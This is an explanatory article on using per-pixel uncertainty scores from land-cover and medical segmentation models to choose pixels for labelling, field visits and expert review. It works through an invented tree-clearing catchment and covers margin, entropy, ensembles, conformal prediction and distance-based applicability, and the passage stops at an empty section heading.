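# Using per-pixel uncertainty to direct human labelling, field visits and data collection

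## What an uncertainty map is and how a labelling loop uses it

A land-cover map gives every small square of ground one class, such as forest, cropland or water. Many of these maps now come from machine-learning models that classify satellite images, and similar models outline organs in medical scans. Such a model can also produce an uncertainty map, which has a number for each pixel measuring how unsure the model is of its answer there. Map-makers use these numbers to decide which pixels to label by eye, which places to visit, which cases to give to an expert and which old labels to recheck. The results then help train the next version of the model. Advocates expect this to reduce the labelling needed for the same accuracy and to increase users' trust in the maps. Most research on field visits comes from mapping, while the largest controlled tests of labelling savings come from medical imaging,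 so results from one field should be applied to the other with care.

### From an image to class probabilities

Segmentation means assigning a class to every pixel of an image. *Dynamic World, Near real-time global 10 m land use land cover mapping* (Brown, Brumby and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google's global land-cover product, Dynamic World, does this. The input is an image from Sentinel-2, a pair of European satellites, with several measurements of reflected visible and infrared light for each 10 m pixel. A neural network combines each pixel's measurements with those of its surroundings and outputs nine numbers between zero and one, one for each class, which add up to one. The class with the highest number becomes the pixel's label on the map.

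That last step discards information. Consider an invented catchment, the running example from here on, which covers 100 square kilometres, or one million pixels at 10 m resolution. A water agency wants to clear invasive pine, gum and wattle trees from it, and its model chooses between four classes: the three kinds of tree and "other cover". (The example resembles a real case. *Uncertainty quantification for probabilistic machine learning in earth observation using conformal prediction* (Singh, Moncrieff and colleagues, 2024) maps the same three kinds of tree in South Africa's Western Cape.) For one pixel the model gives pine a probability of 0.95. For another it gives pine 0.48, gum 0.41, wattle 0.06 and other cover 0.05. The finished map shows both pixels as pine.

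An uncertainty score restores the difference between the two pixels. The simplest score is one minus the highest class probability, which gives 0.05 for the first pixel and 0.52 for the second. Other formulas use the gap between the top two probabilities or the spread across all classes. The scores of all million pixels, laid out as an image, form the uncertainty map. A pixel is flagged if its score passes a chosen threshold, so a threshold of 0.4 would flag the second pixel but not the first. Map users already do something similar. Land & Carbon Lab's data page *Dynamic World* (2024) advises keeping only pixels whose top probability passes a threshold. That removes the doubtful pixels from the analysis, whereas a labelling loop has people examine them.

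Sialelli, Young and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products*, a guide to making maps from Earth observation (EO) data, that modern networks are usually overconfident. When such a network gives a probability of 0.95, it is right less than 95% of the time. They quote the makers of WorldCereal, a global cropland map, who warn that its confidence layer "does not reflect actual accuracy". A rough ranking of pixels is enough for hiding the worst ones. For deciding where to collect new data, Sialelli and colleagues want the scores calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches the observed rate of correct answers.

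### Two reasons for a high score

A 10 m pixel at the edge of a wood may be half forest and half field. The satellite records a blend of light from both, so the model's probabilities split between the two classes. Labelling another thousand edge pixels would barely change the split, because the image does not determine a single right class. This kind of uncertainty is called aleatoric. Singh and colleagues list sensor noise and inaccurate atmospheric correction among its sources, and Sialelli and colleagues add errors and disagreements in the labels.

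Suppose the training data for a crop map contain only wheat and maize, but farmers in one district grow sunflowers. The model has no sunflower class and no examples of how a sunflower field changes colour over a season. Its uncertainty there is epistemic, meaning it comes from too little or unsuitable training data, and labelling some sunflower fields would reduce it.

Labelling helps most where epistemic uncertainty is high, but a single uncertainty score often mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. A crop missing from the training data may also not raise the score at all. Class probabilities add up to one over the classes the model has, so a sunflower field can be classified as wheat with a probability of 0.97. An overconfident model, in the words of Sialelli and colleagues, "forecloses this feedback loop", since its uncertainty map fails to show the places where new data would help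 most.

### What a label costs

Sentinel-2 images are free and cover the globe every few days, but labels are scarce. *Mapping on a Budget* (Betti, Sanni et al., 2025) describes typical training sets as small, clustered in space and taken from surveys done for other purposes. How scarce labels are depends a lot on what they must record and whether someone has to travel to collect them.

Photo-interpretation is labelling by eye from imagery, without visiting the place. For Dynamic World, 25 people with experience of this work labelled about 4,000 image tiles, and 45 people without it labelled about 20,000 more. Brown and colleagues asked them to cover at least 70% of each tile in 20 to 60 minutes, which comes to between 8,000 and 24,000 hours for the whole set. The labellers could also consult sharper satellite images and street-level photographs, which is a large part of why a person can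 identify a pixel that the model cannot. They had little trouble with water, trees and crops, but more with shrubland and flooded vegetation. In training, Brown and colleagues gave experts' labels more weight, putting roughly 82% on the class an expert named and roughly 73% on the class a non-expert named.

One Dynamic World tile measures 510 by 510 pixels, about 26 square kilometres, so just under four tiles would cover the invented catchment. One person could label all of it in an afternoon, so the agency would hardly need an uncertainty map to decide what to label if it only wanted to know where the trees are. But Dynamic World puts pine, gum and wattle into a single "trees" class, and telling them apart takes local knowledge. Singh and colleagues found their examples by combining high-resolution imagery with knowledge of where the species grow in the area, and ended with fewer than 1,500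 labelled points.

Field visits add travel. A remote valley takes no longer to label by photo-interpretation than a roadside, but visiting it may take a day, and terrain or safety can rule out a visit. Togo's annual agricultural survey reaches just 2,000 households in the whole country, which Betti and colleagues attribute to the high cost of collecting data on the ground. Even the European Union's well-funded land survey, LUCAS, whose purpose is to send surveyors to sample points, labels some points in the office. *Harmonised LUCAS in-situ data and photos on land cover and use* (2020) reports that, over five surveys, 73% of the data came from observation on the ground and 16% from photo-interpretation in the office, which was used for points that were hard to reach or unlikely to change.

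### One round of the loop

Active learning uses the model's current state to choose which examples people label next. It proceeds in rounds, and a round in the invented catchment might go like this.

The agency's analyst trains a first model on 600 labelled pixels. The model classifies all million pixels, and the uncertainty map shows a score for each. Suppose 50,000 pixels, covering five square kilometres, score above the threshold. The analyst can get only 200 more labels, so they must choose the queries, which are the pixels (or regions, or whole images) that a person will label. The 200 highest-scoring pixels are often a poor choice, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other and all 200 might lie in one plantation. The analyst therefore spreads the queries out. A colleague labels most of them from sharp aerial photographs, and the field crew gets a list of the stands that can't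 be identified that way. The analyst then trains a second model on all 800 labels and replaces the first uncertainty map with a new one.

*Uncertainty and active learning*, a chapter in the online book for the satellite image time series classification package sits, describes a small real example from an area beside the Samuel hydroelectric dam in Rondônia, Brazil. A first model was trained on 480 labelled time series in four classes: forest, cleared land, highly degraded land and burned land. It mapped the forest and clearings correctly but misclassified the area flooded by the dam, because no training example represented water or wetland. The uncertainty scores were highest there. The software then picked 20 points with scores of at least 0.5, taking no more than one from any small window to spread them out. All 20 were in the flooded area and were given a new label, "Wetland". After retraining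 on the 500 samples, the map was visibly better, though some exposed soil was still classified as burned.

In this example, the uncertainty map only showed where to look, and the useful step was a person recognising that a class was missing. The evidence is two maps side by side, with no accuracy figure and no random baseline, which here would mean using the same 20 labels on randomly chosen points. Some of those points would probably have fallen in the flooded area too. The example also takes a shortcut by giving all 20 points the same label at once. For real work, the chapter recommends examining and labelling each point individually.

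### Four uses of a flagged pixel

Suppose the pixel at 0.48 pine and 0.41 gum lies on a steep slope above the river. The agency has four options for this pixel, which differ in where it uses the answer.

The analyst's answer can become a new training label. For example, the analyst studies a sharp photograph and labels the pixel "gum", and that label is added to the training set. The pixel may be of no interest in itself. How useful its label is depends on how much it improves the map across the thousands of similar pixels elsewhere, so an unusual pixel with few others like it is a poor choice to label, however high its uncertainty score.

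If the two species can't be told apart in photographs, the agency can send a crew to check on the ground. The crew can collect evidence that no image contains and record other stands on the way, but the agency has to plan the visit around roads, weather and staff.

Alternatively, the agency may need a decision now, for example because a clearing team leaves on Monday and has to know whether a stand is pine. A botanist identifies the trees, and that answer replaces the model's for that pixel. Handing over the decision in this way is called deferral. The decision to defer depends on the consequences of an error at that one place, so a pixel that is half pine and half gum may merit a botanist's attention even though it is nearly useless as a training label. Singh and colleagues suggest turning to better data, a field officer or local experts. They point to medical research in which a system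 learns when to read a case itself and when to leave it to a clinician.

Finally, the existing training data may be wrong. For example, a training point on the same slope may be labelled "pine" from an old survey when the trees there are gums. One wrong label can make the model less certain about every similar pixel, and sits lists mislabelled samples, along with missing classes, as a source of uncertainty. Correcting the old label can then help more than adding a new one next to it.

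One answer often serves more than one purpose, as when the botanist's Monday decision also goes into the training set. But the best pixels to query differ between purposes, so an agency that picks its queries for Monday's clearing will generally not pick the ones that would most improve next year's map.

### The improvement cycle

Singh and colleagues combine these uses in one proposal. They suggest that pixels flagged for human attention can supply the feedback for an "improvement cycle", in which people visit or label the uncertain places and fix inaccurate labels, and the model improves. They flag pixels using prediction sets, which list the classes a pixel may belong to at a stated confidence level. A pixel whose set contains only pine is a candidate for clearing. If the set contains pine and at least one other class, the pixel could "be prioritised for subsequent labelling or field visits",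 as they write in the preprint. They expect visits to such places to reduce uncertainty the most, and they expect trust and adoption to rise as well.

The paper argues for the cycle but does not run it, since its experiments stop at the uncertainty maps. Prediction sets also combine aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, as the paper explains, so the agency cannot tell from a long set whether a visit would improve the model. Singh and colleagues found high uncertainty along object boundaries, where pixels mix two kinds of cover. Visiting those pixels would establish what grows there but might do little to improve the next model.

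The preprint cites Kamar (2016), *Directions in Hybrid Intelligence*, a short review from Microsoft Research, for the idea of people and machines improving together. Kamar observes that AI systems make mistakes and that human help is valuable but costly, and proposes systems that work out when to ask for it. Such a system needs an estimate of its own abilities, a model of the people who might help (what they can do, when they are available, what they cost) and a way of weighing the two. Human feedback can then start a "virtuous improvement cycle" from which the system keeps learning. An uncertainty map covers only the estimate of the machine's own abilities, and doesn't include travel times to field sites or how often a botanist misidentifies a plant.

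The numbers in Kamar's review come from Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classify images of galaxies. A program called CrowdSynth predicted how accurate the computer's analysis and each volunteer would be, and requested another opinion only when its expected value exceeded its cost. It matched the full accuracy of the original project with 47% of the volunteers' work, and under a fixed budget it gained 2.4 times as much as randomly assigning people to images. This is good evidence for choosing carefully which volunteers to ask about which images, but it doesn't show how much a model gains from retraining on their answers.

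Betti and colleagues consider active learning well suited to labelling from imagery, which is quick and costs about the same for every image. They consider it less practical for ground surveys, which need planning in advance and usually take place in a single round. The agency's analyst could do several rounds of photo-interpretation in a month, but the field crew may get one trip a season, so its stops have to be chosen well the first time.

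## Computing an uncertainty score for each pixel and checking that it finds errors

The stands a field crew visits depend on the uncertainty formula as well as the model, because two formulas applied to the same class probabilities can give different stands the highest scores. Both formulas can also miss a stand that looks unlike anything in the training data. The agency needs evidence that high scores coincide with errors before it uses the season's only field trip to visit high-scoring stands.

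### Three scores from one set of probabilities

Suppose the catchment model gives a pixel in the valley probabilities of 0.48 for pine, 0.34 for gum, 0.12 for wattle and 0.06 for other cover. Analysts usually reduce these to one number with one of three formulas. Least confidence, the score introduced earlier, is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. The margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities, here 0.48 − 0.34 = 0.14. A small margin means high uncertainty, so the analyst sorts pixels from the smallest margin to the largest. Entropy uses every class. It is calculated by multiplying each probability by its natural logarithm, adding the products and changing the sign.

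H = −Σ p ln p = 0.35 + 0.37 + 0.25 + 0.17 = 1.14 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms. With four classes, entropy runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats, when all four are equally probable.

The pixel on the slope above the river has pine 0.48, gum 0.41, wattle 0.06 and other cover 0.05. Its least confidence is 0.52, the same as the valley pixel's. Its margin of 0.07 puts it ahead of the valley pixel in the queue for labelling, but its entropy of 1.04 nats puts it behind. The margin depends only on the gap between the two leading classes, while entropy also counts the probability spread over the others. An agency whose main problem is telling pine from gum would probably prefer the margin.

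All three scores need only one model and one prediction per image. If a product publishes its class probabilities, as Dynamic World does, users can compute the scores without having the model. Canada's national map of tree species already comes with a score related to the margin, on which lower values mean more uncertainty. Singh and colleagues give its formula, which uses the votes of the decision trees in a random forest: 100 × (1 − votes for the second class ÷ votes for the first). If 48 decision trees voted for pine and 34 for gum, the score would be 29.

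### Scores that need several predictions

Least confidence, margin and entropy can't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. That requires several predictions for the same pixel, for example from an ensemble of models trained on the same labels from different random starting points.

Take an ensemble of two models choosing between pine and gum. If both give 0.5 and 0.5, the average is 0.5 and 0.5, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. If one gives 0.9 and 0.1 while the other gives 0.1 and 0.9, the average and its entropy are exactly the same. The difference appears in the mutual information:

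mutual information = entropy of the averaged probabilities − average of the members' own entropies

For the two models that agree, the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.693 = 0. For the two that contradict each other, each model's own entropy is only 0.325, so the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. The selection rule based on this quantity is often called BALD, or Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (*Dependency-aware Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Active Learning*, 2025). The usual theory treats the entropy of the average prediction as total uncertainty, mutual information as its epistemic part and the models' average entropy as its aleatoric part (Kahl, Lüth and colleagues, *VALUES*, 2024).

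Training several models to get several predictions takes a lot of computation. Dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a neural network, takes less. The analyst leaves it on while predicting, so each pass gives a slightly different answer. Test-time augmentation keeps the network fixed and changes the image instead, for example by flipping it. The dropout and ensemble counts in the table are the settings that Tan, Wang and Mcbeth used in *Uncertainty-Error correlations in Evidential Deep Learning models for biomedical segmentation* (2024).

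| Source of the predictions | Models to train | Predictions per image | Mutual information available |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 1 | No |
| Dropout passes | 1 | 30 | Yes |
| Test-time augmentation | 1 | One per altered copy | Yes |
| Ensemble | 5 | 5 | Yes |

Kahl and colleagues compared these options on three kinds of images: artificial spheres and cubes, lung nodules in CT scans that four radiologists each outlined, and street scenes, where the models were trained on video-game images and tested on real photographs. Ensembles performed most reliably across tasks, and test-time augmentation was often a substitute that took little compute. Earlier papers disagreed over whether augmentation captures aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty, and these results favoured epistemic.

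On the artificial shapes, each measure captured the kind of uncertainty it should in theory. On the lung scans, however, the radiologists disagreed mostly about the edges of nodules, and measures meant to capture only epistemic uncertainty often rose at those edges too. High mutual information along a forest boundary is therefore weak evidence that more labels would help there.

Whether the extra predictions are worth computing depends on the errors the agency wants to find. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, a paper about a Python package of that name, tested many methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A single model was highly competitive at rejecting photographs it would probably misclassify, but ensembles clearly beat it at detecting photographs from quite different collections. An agency mapping familiar forest could therefore start with one model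 and use an ensemble for districts unlike those in the training data.

### Prediction sets, step by step

All the scores so far depend on probabilities that may be overconfident. Conformal prediction uses labelled pixels that the model has not seen to turn the probabilities into prediction sets with a stated error rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version. In the catchment, with 99 pixels set aside and a confidence level of 90%, it works like this:

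1. The trained model predicts class probabilities for each of the 99 calibration pixels.
2. The analyst gives each pixel a score of one minus the probability of its true class. A pine pixel with pine at 0.80 scores 0.20, and a gum pixel with gum at 0.25 scores 0.75.
3. The analyst sorts the 99 scores and takes the one at position (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90, counting from the smallest. Suppose it is 0.70.
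4. For every new pixel, the prediction set includes each class whose own score, one minus its probability, is at most 0.70. In other words, it includes every class with a probability of at least 0.30.

The valley pixel's four scores are 0.52, 0.66, 0.88 and 0.94, so its set is pine and gum. A pixel with a probability of 0.95 for pine gets a set with pine alone. A pixel with probabilities of 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22 gets an empty set, because no class reaches 0.30. An analyst who sorts pixels by set size has to move the empty sets to the uncertain end, because they reflect confusion between classes.

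The 90% guarantee follows from a counting argument. If a new pixel comes from the same source as the calibration pixels, its true-class score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions among the 100 scores. In 90 of those positions it does not exceed the calibration score at position 90, so the set contains the true class. The argument doesn't depend on the model's quality, so the guarantee holds even for a bad model, though its sets will be larger. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores were random noise, the sets would be random collections of classes, just large enough to contain the true class 90% of the time.

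The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration samples the analyst might have drawn, so the threshold from any particular 99 pixels will be somewhat too strict or too loose. By the formula in Angelopoulos and Bates, the true coverage (the share of sets that contain the right class) has a standard deviation of about three percentage points with 99 calibration pixels. They recommend about 1,000, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92%. The agency has 600 labelled pixels, and any it sets aside for calibration can't be used for training.

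Set size is a coarse score for choosing queries because, with four classes, it takes only a few values. Thousands of pixels may share the set of pine and gum, and the analyst still needs the margin or another score to rank them.

### Where the 90% can fail

The counting argument requires exchangeability, which means that swapping calibration pixels with new ones would not change the statistics. If all 99 calibration pixels come from one plantation, or the map extends to a valley with different soils and a different satellite viewing angle, 90% coverage is no longer guaranteed.

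Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all pixels. If wattle grows on 5% of the catchment, sets that always omit wattle still reach 90% overall if they contain the right class for 95% of the other pixels. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) describes average coverage as weighted by how common each class is, so a single threshold systematically under-covers rare and difficult classes. The rare class may be the species that the water agency most wants to catch early.

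Setting a separate threshold for each class fixes this if every class has enough calibration pixels. At 90% confidence, each class needs at least nine. With only five wattle pixels, the threshold would be the sixth-smallest of five scores, which does not exist, so the only safe choice is to include wattle in every set. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) reports the same problem with plant photographs from 1,081 species. Existing methods gave either small sets that often left out rare species or sets too large for a user to check. The paper proposes methods that allow compromises between the two.

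Coverage can fall below its target when a model is applied to images from a new place or source. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) tested a method designed for such shifts on satellite images of 62 kinds of land use. Overall coverage was 88.6% against a target of 90%, with a median of about seven classes per prediction set. Coverage was near or above the target in Africa, the Americas and Oceania, while Asia and Europe were harder. In medical imaging, *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the coverage guarantee failed on images from a new source and returned after recalibration on 1,000 labelled images from that source. The agency could recalibrate in the same way for a new valley, but it would have to pay for the calibration labels before it had a trustworthy map of where to look.

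### Prediction sets on real maps

Singh and colleagues proposed the method for satellite mapping because few maps included any uncertainty information. They reviewed 241 datasets in the catalogues of Google Earth Engine, a cloud platform for satellite data, and found that 87 came from machine learning. Only 17 of those 87 reported uncertainty. Of the 17, they found only one that had even partly evaluated the quality of its uncertainty estimates.

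Singh and colleagues mapped pine, gum and wattle in the Western Cape with a random forest and a 90% coverage target. On test points, 92% of the sets contained the true class, which is consistent with the target, since a test sample of a few hundred points can easily be off by two percentage points. The average set held 1.53 classes. They take that as a sign of mostly confident predictions, which seems generous, because if every set held one or two classes, 53% would hold two.

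The map showed high uncertainty over farmland and towns. Singh and colleagues had collected their training, calibration and test points only on natural land, so the model had no examples of either. It was therefore correct to flag these areas, and the result shows that uncertainty scores can sometimes reveal a gap in the training data. But the flags are of little use to an agency that clears trees from natural slopes, because it would mask out farms and towns anyway. The 92% coverage figure does not apply to farms, since the test points were all on natural land.

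For Dynamic World, 80% of the 409 labelled validation tiles were used for calibration and 20% for testing. Most water and built-up pixels received a set with only one class. A third map predicted tree height across Africa, so it produced a range of heights for each pixel instead of a set of classes. Whole countries were assigned at random to training, calibration or testing, which is a tougher check than mixing points from the same place. The ranges were meant to contain the measured height 95% of the time and did so 95.15% of the time, but they were 9.28 m wide on average and wider over salt pans and desert. The coverage across unseen countries is encouraging, although it is again an average and the ranges could still fail in one country.

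### Distance from the training data

A random forest flagged the Western Cape's farms, but an overconfident model might not have. A more direct check is to measure how different each pixel is from the training examples, without using the model's predictions. *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) uses this measure to define the Area of Applicability, where the error measured in testing should still hold on average.

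The dissimilarity index is the distance from a new pixel to its nearest training pixel, divided by the average distance between training pixels. The distances are calculated after putting all input variables (reflectance, elevation, rainfall and so on) on a common scale and multiplying each by its importance in the model. For example, if the nearest training pixel is 2.46 units away and the average distance is 2.29, the index is 1.07. An index of 0 means that the model has trained on an identical pixel.

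The cut-off comes from the training data. In cross-validation, an analyst trains a model on all but one part of the training data, tests it on that part, and repeats this for each part. Meyer and Pebesma compute each training pixel's index against the parts that exclude it, then set the cut-off at the value that 95% of training pixels fall below. Pixels above the cut-off are outside the area of applicability. Holding back whole clusters matters because neighbouring pixels in the same stand are nearly identical, and splitting them between parts would make the cut-off far too strict.

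The method was tested on 972 simulated maps of Europe, where the true value was known everywhere. In one case examined in detail, with 50 training points, the typical error was 0.07 inside the area, close to the cross-validation estimate of 0.08, and 0.38 outside it. The index had a correlation of 0.71 with the true error. The spread of predictions among the random forest's trees, the usual uncertainty measure for such a model, had a quite different pattern from the errors.

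These simulations favour the method, as Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge. The simulated variable was a clear function of the inputs, so most errors came from missing training data. On a real map, pine and gum may look alike from space, so pixels near a training point could have a low distance score but a high error rate. A large distance also does not prove an error, since a model may extrapolate correctly by luck. The original index also gives a pixel near one isolated training point the same score as a pixel near fifty. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes a later version of the software that also counts the training points within the cut-off distance.

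Singh and colleagues object that the method offers no guarantee like conformal prediction's, needs a lot of computation and is available mainly in the R programming language. Still, it suits planning new data collection, a use that Meyer and Pebesma suggest. An analyst can add a few candidate sites to the training set and recompute the map of distances without labels for those sites, and so compare two field routes before anyone travels.

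### Which uncertainty should choose the labels

In theory, the agency should query pixels with high epistemic uncertainty. Two studies from 2026 give apparently opposite answers on whether this works.

Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, built an artificial world in which they knew the exact answer. They trained generative models, one for each class, on small ImageNet photographs. Each could produce new images of its class and also calculate how likely any image was under that class. From those likelihoods they computed the true probability of every class for every image. They defined epistemic uncertainty as the gap between the true probabilities p and the classifier's probabilities q, summed over the classes:

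KL = Σ p ln(p ÷ q)

For the same number of labels, selecting images by this gap improved accuracy 1.6 times as much as selecting by entropy. It also needed 47.8% fewer queries to reach the same accuracy midway through the experiment. Selecting by entropy used labels on images that were inherently ambiguous.

Hofman and colleagues ran active learning with ordinary estimates on two tabular datasets and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They started with 1,000 randomly chosen labels and added 1,000 per round. On the tabular data, no method beat a plain model with margin sampling, and most did not beat random selection. Total uncertainty scores consistently outperformed epistemic scores. On CIFAR-10, ensembles did better than the plain model, but mainly because an ensemble is a more accurate classifier. Even with randomly chosen labels, the ensemble matched the plain model with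 margin sampling. Margin was again the best selection rule, and epistemic scores did no better than total scores.

Both results can hold because the studies used the same name for different quantities. Khorasani and colleagues' score is the classifier's actual error, computed from true probabilities that nobody has for a real catchment, so it gives an upper limit on what selection by uncertainty could achieve. Hofman and colleagues' epistemic scores are estimates, mostly from disagreement among models, and models trained on the same few labels can agree on a wrong answer. They suggest that the weak results may come from poor estimates rather than from a flaw in the idea of selecting by epistemic uncertainty. They also suggest that the margin does well because near-ties cluster at the boundary between classes, where labels help to locate the boundary even when some are ambiguous.

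The pool of unlabelled data probably matters too. Hofman and colleagues drew their starting labels at random from the same data as the later queries, so the pool contained little that was wholly new. Kahl and colleagues instead added labels from a source that differed from the starting data, such as real streets after video-game streets. In these tests, epistemic scores generally beat total uncertainty, except in one of the two lung tasks, but the improvement over random selection was marginal in two of the three tests.

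For the catchment, these results favour using the margin to separate species that the training data already cover. Distance from the training data, or disagreement in an ensemble, is more promising for finding valleys that the training data miss. The experiments used photographs, tables and medical scans, so the agency should treat these choices as a starting point and label some random pixels for comparison.

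### Testing whether a score finds errors

Suppose the agency labels 200 randomly chosen pixels that played no part in training, and the map is wrong at 40 of them. The analyst sorts the 200 by uncertainty score, sets aside the most uncertain and counts the errors that remain. The numbers here are invented:

| Share of pixels flagged | Errors among the flagged pixels | Error rate in the rest |
|---|---|---|
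| 0% | 0 of 40 | 20% |
| 10% | 14 of 40 | 14% |
| 20% | 24 of 40 | 10% |
| 50% | 35 of 40 | 5% |

A useless score would leave the error rate among the unflagged pixels near 20% however many the analyst flagged. A perfect score would bring it to zero once 20% of pixels were flagged, because those would be exactly the 40 errors. The table also helps the analyst decide how many pixels to check. Going from 10% to 20% flagged catches ten more errors for 20 more pixels checked, while going from 20% to 50% catches eleven more for 60.

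Kahl and colleagues plot the same relationship as a risk-coverage curve, where "coverage" means the share of cases kept, not the coverage of prediction sets. They summarise the curve by the area under it, where smaller is better. A more accurate model gets a smaller area even with a poor uncertainty score, so they also report how much the area exceeds that of a perfect ranking. An agency comparing two scores from the same model can skip that correction.

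Tan and colleagues used two other measures on heart and prostate scans. One is the correlation between a pixel's score and whether the pixel is wrong. The other is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of scores for right and wrong pixels. In the table, flagging 20% of pixels catches 24 of 40 errors (60%) and 16 of 160 correct pixels (10%), a gap of 0.50. Tan and colleagues found the strongest link between uncertainty and error in evidential deep learning, a method in which one network outputs a distribution over the class probabilities. In Hofman and colleagues' ImageNet tests, however, evidential methods did worse than the plain single model, which is a good reason to test a score on one's own data. When Tan and colleagues used the evidential scores to choose training images, the final segmentations were only about as good as with entropy,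 so a score that finds errors better does not necessarily choose better images to label.

Ranking pixels by how likely they are to be wrong doesn't require calibrated probabilities. If a model always gave 0.99 where it should give 0.90, and 0.90 where it should give 0.70, the order of pixels would be unchanged and so would the error curve. Calibration matters once the agency uses the numbers themselves, for example to flag every pixel with more than a 30% chance of error. To check calibration, the analyst groups pixels by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share that the model got right.

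Averaging those gaps weighted by pixel count can hide a problem. Suppose 900 of 1,000 test pixels have a confidence of 0.95 and are right 94% of the time, while the other 100 have a confidence of 0.60 and are right 40% of the time. Weighting by pixel count gives an error of 0.029, which looks small, but weighting both groups equally gives 0.105. Kahl and colleagues chose equal weights because background pixels would otherwise dominate, and the same reasoning applies in a catchment that is mostly "other cover".

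If the agency queries whole tiles or stands, testing pixel by pixel is not enough, because it has to combine many pixel scores into one. Kahl and colleagues found the choice of method crucial and often neglected. In scans with a single object, the sum of all the scores mostly reflected the object's size, so they also tried taking the highest total in any small window and averaging only the scores above a threshold. For active learning, the window worked better on the lung scans, and the sum over the whole image worked best on street scenes. In one test of detecting unfamiliar lung scans, the differences between these methods exceeded the variation from every other choice. Kahl and colleagues recommend trying several methods on each new dataset, which takes little extra computation because the pixel scores already exist.

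## Sorting flagged pixels and turning them into labelling tasks

Pixels have high uncertainty for different reasons, and a new label would help with only some of them. The analyst can therefore sort the flagged pixels by likely cause before choosing which ones to label.

| Likely cause | Signs | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Land cover missing from the training data | A large, compact patch that resembles no training example | Label more of it, and add a class if necessary |
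| Boundary or mixed pixel | A strip one or two pixels wide between patches that the model classifies confidently | Usually leave it |
| Suspect training label | The pixels resemble a training point whose label a photograph contradicts | Inspect the old label |
| Class not visible in the imagery | A person looking at the sharpest photograph can't decide either | Visit |
| Outside the map's purpose | The land is of a kind that the map's users don't need mapped | Mask it |

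In the catchment, 50,000 pixels score above the threshold (the numbers here are invented). Masking might come first because it needs only an existing land-use map. It removes 14,000 pixels on farms and in villages, where the agency doesn't clear trees. Software then marks another 21,000 that lie on the line between two confidently classified patches.

The analyst looks at the remaining 15,000 pixels in sharp photographs, patch by patch. Of these, 9,000 lie on a slope that burned two years ago, and none of the 600 training pixels shows regrowth after a fire. Another 5,000 are in shaded stands where pine and gum look the same even in the photographs, so the analyst adds them to the field crew's list. The last 1,000 resemble an old survey point labelled "pine" that appears to be among gums, so the analyst rechecks that label.

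The analyst has now set aside 70% of the flagged pixels without labelling any, and some of those decisions will be wrong. For example, a strip of wattle along a stream may be only two pixels wide, and the software would treat it as a boundary. Checking 50 randomly chosen boundary pixels before dropping all 21,000 would probably reveal such a mistake.

Leaving boundary pixels alone is reasonable at 10 m resolution, but researchers who work with sharper images dispute the practice. Shan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Edge-guided and Class-balanced Active Learning for Semantic Segmentation of Aerial Images*, observe that a network's errors and its low-confidence pixels both cluster at edges, so they turn the edges into labelling tasks. An edge detector finds the lines in an image, software widens them into bands, and people label the bands. The model's confident predictions supply labels for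 the interiors.

The whole method improved on the best earlier ones by more than 11.2% on three benchmark datasets. It also included several class-balancing measures, so the edge bands account for only part of the gain. Pixel size explains much of the disagreement. In one of the datasets, from Vaihingen, Germany, pixels are 9 cm wide, and an annotator can usually see which side of a roof edge a pixel is on. When pixels are 10 m wide, an edge pixel usually covers both classes, so neither label is right.

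### What the annotator receives

A query can be a single pixel, a fixed square, a superpixel (a small group of similar adjacent pixels) or a whole image. Whole images are the simplest to organise, but annotators then spend most of their time on areas that the model already gets right. *A²LC* (2025) describes the same problem in label-correction research, where early studies queried whole images and later ones moved to superpixels.

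*CEREALS* (Mackowiak, Lenz and colleagues, 2018) measured the difference on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes photographed from a car. The accuracy measure was mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, intersection over union is the number of pixels that both the model and the correct mask assign to the class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. The mIoU is the average over all classes. With whole images chosen by entropy, a network needed labels for 35.3% of the pixels to reach 95% of the mIoU it achieves with the full training set. Choosing squares 512 pixels wide cut that to 16.7%, and squares 128 pixels wide cut it to 10.0%.

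Cai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Spatial Diversity for Region-based Active Learning*, also found that smaller squares gave better results for the same number of labelled pixels, because the labels covered more varied content. The sizes don't carry over to satellite maps. At 10 m resolution, a square 128 pixels on each side covers 1.6 square kilometres, and about 60 of them would fill the catchment.

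Superpixels save the most work per label. Software groups the pixels, the annotator clicks once to name the main class, and every pixel in the group receives that label, so pixels of other classes are mislabelled. To measure the effect of these errors, Wu, Marquez-Neila and colleagues (2024), in *Active Learning with Context Sampling and One-vs-Rest Entropy for Semantic Segmentation*, trained the same network on the original masks and on masks in which each superpixel had a single class. On Cityscapes, mIoU fell from 67.5 to 62.0. On Pascal VOC, whose everyday photographs mostly show a few large objects, it stayed at 57.5.

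Mackowiak and colleagues point out that grouping software often fails where one class changes smoothly into the next, and the catchment is probably closer to this harder case. If gum thins out into pine over 100 m, the software may put both in one group, and labelling that group with a single click would mislabel some of the trees.

Single pixels avoid this problem. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) note in *Diffusion-Driven Two-Stage Active Learning for Low-Budget Semantic Segmentation* that single pixels take the least labelling effort per query, although each answer carries little information. Each answer is also easy to check later, because it records one decision at one place. Single pixels are the natural choice for the agency, which has 200 labels and 10 m pixels. Squares or superpixels make more sense on aerial photographs, where a tree crown covers hundreds of pixels.

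### Combining pixel scores

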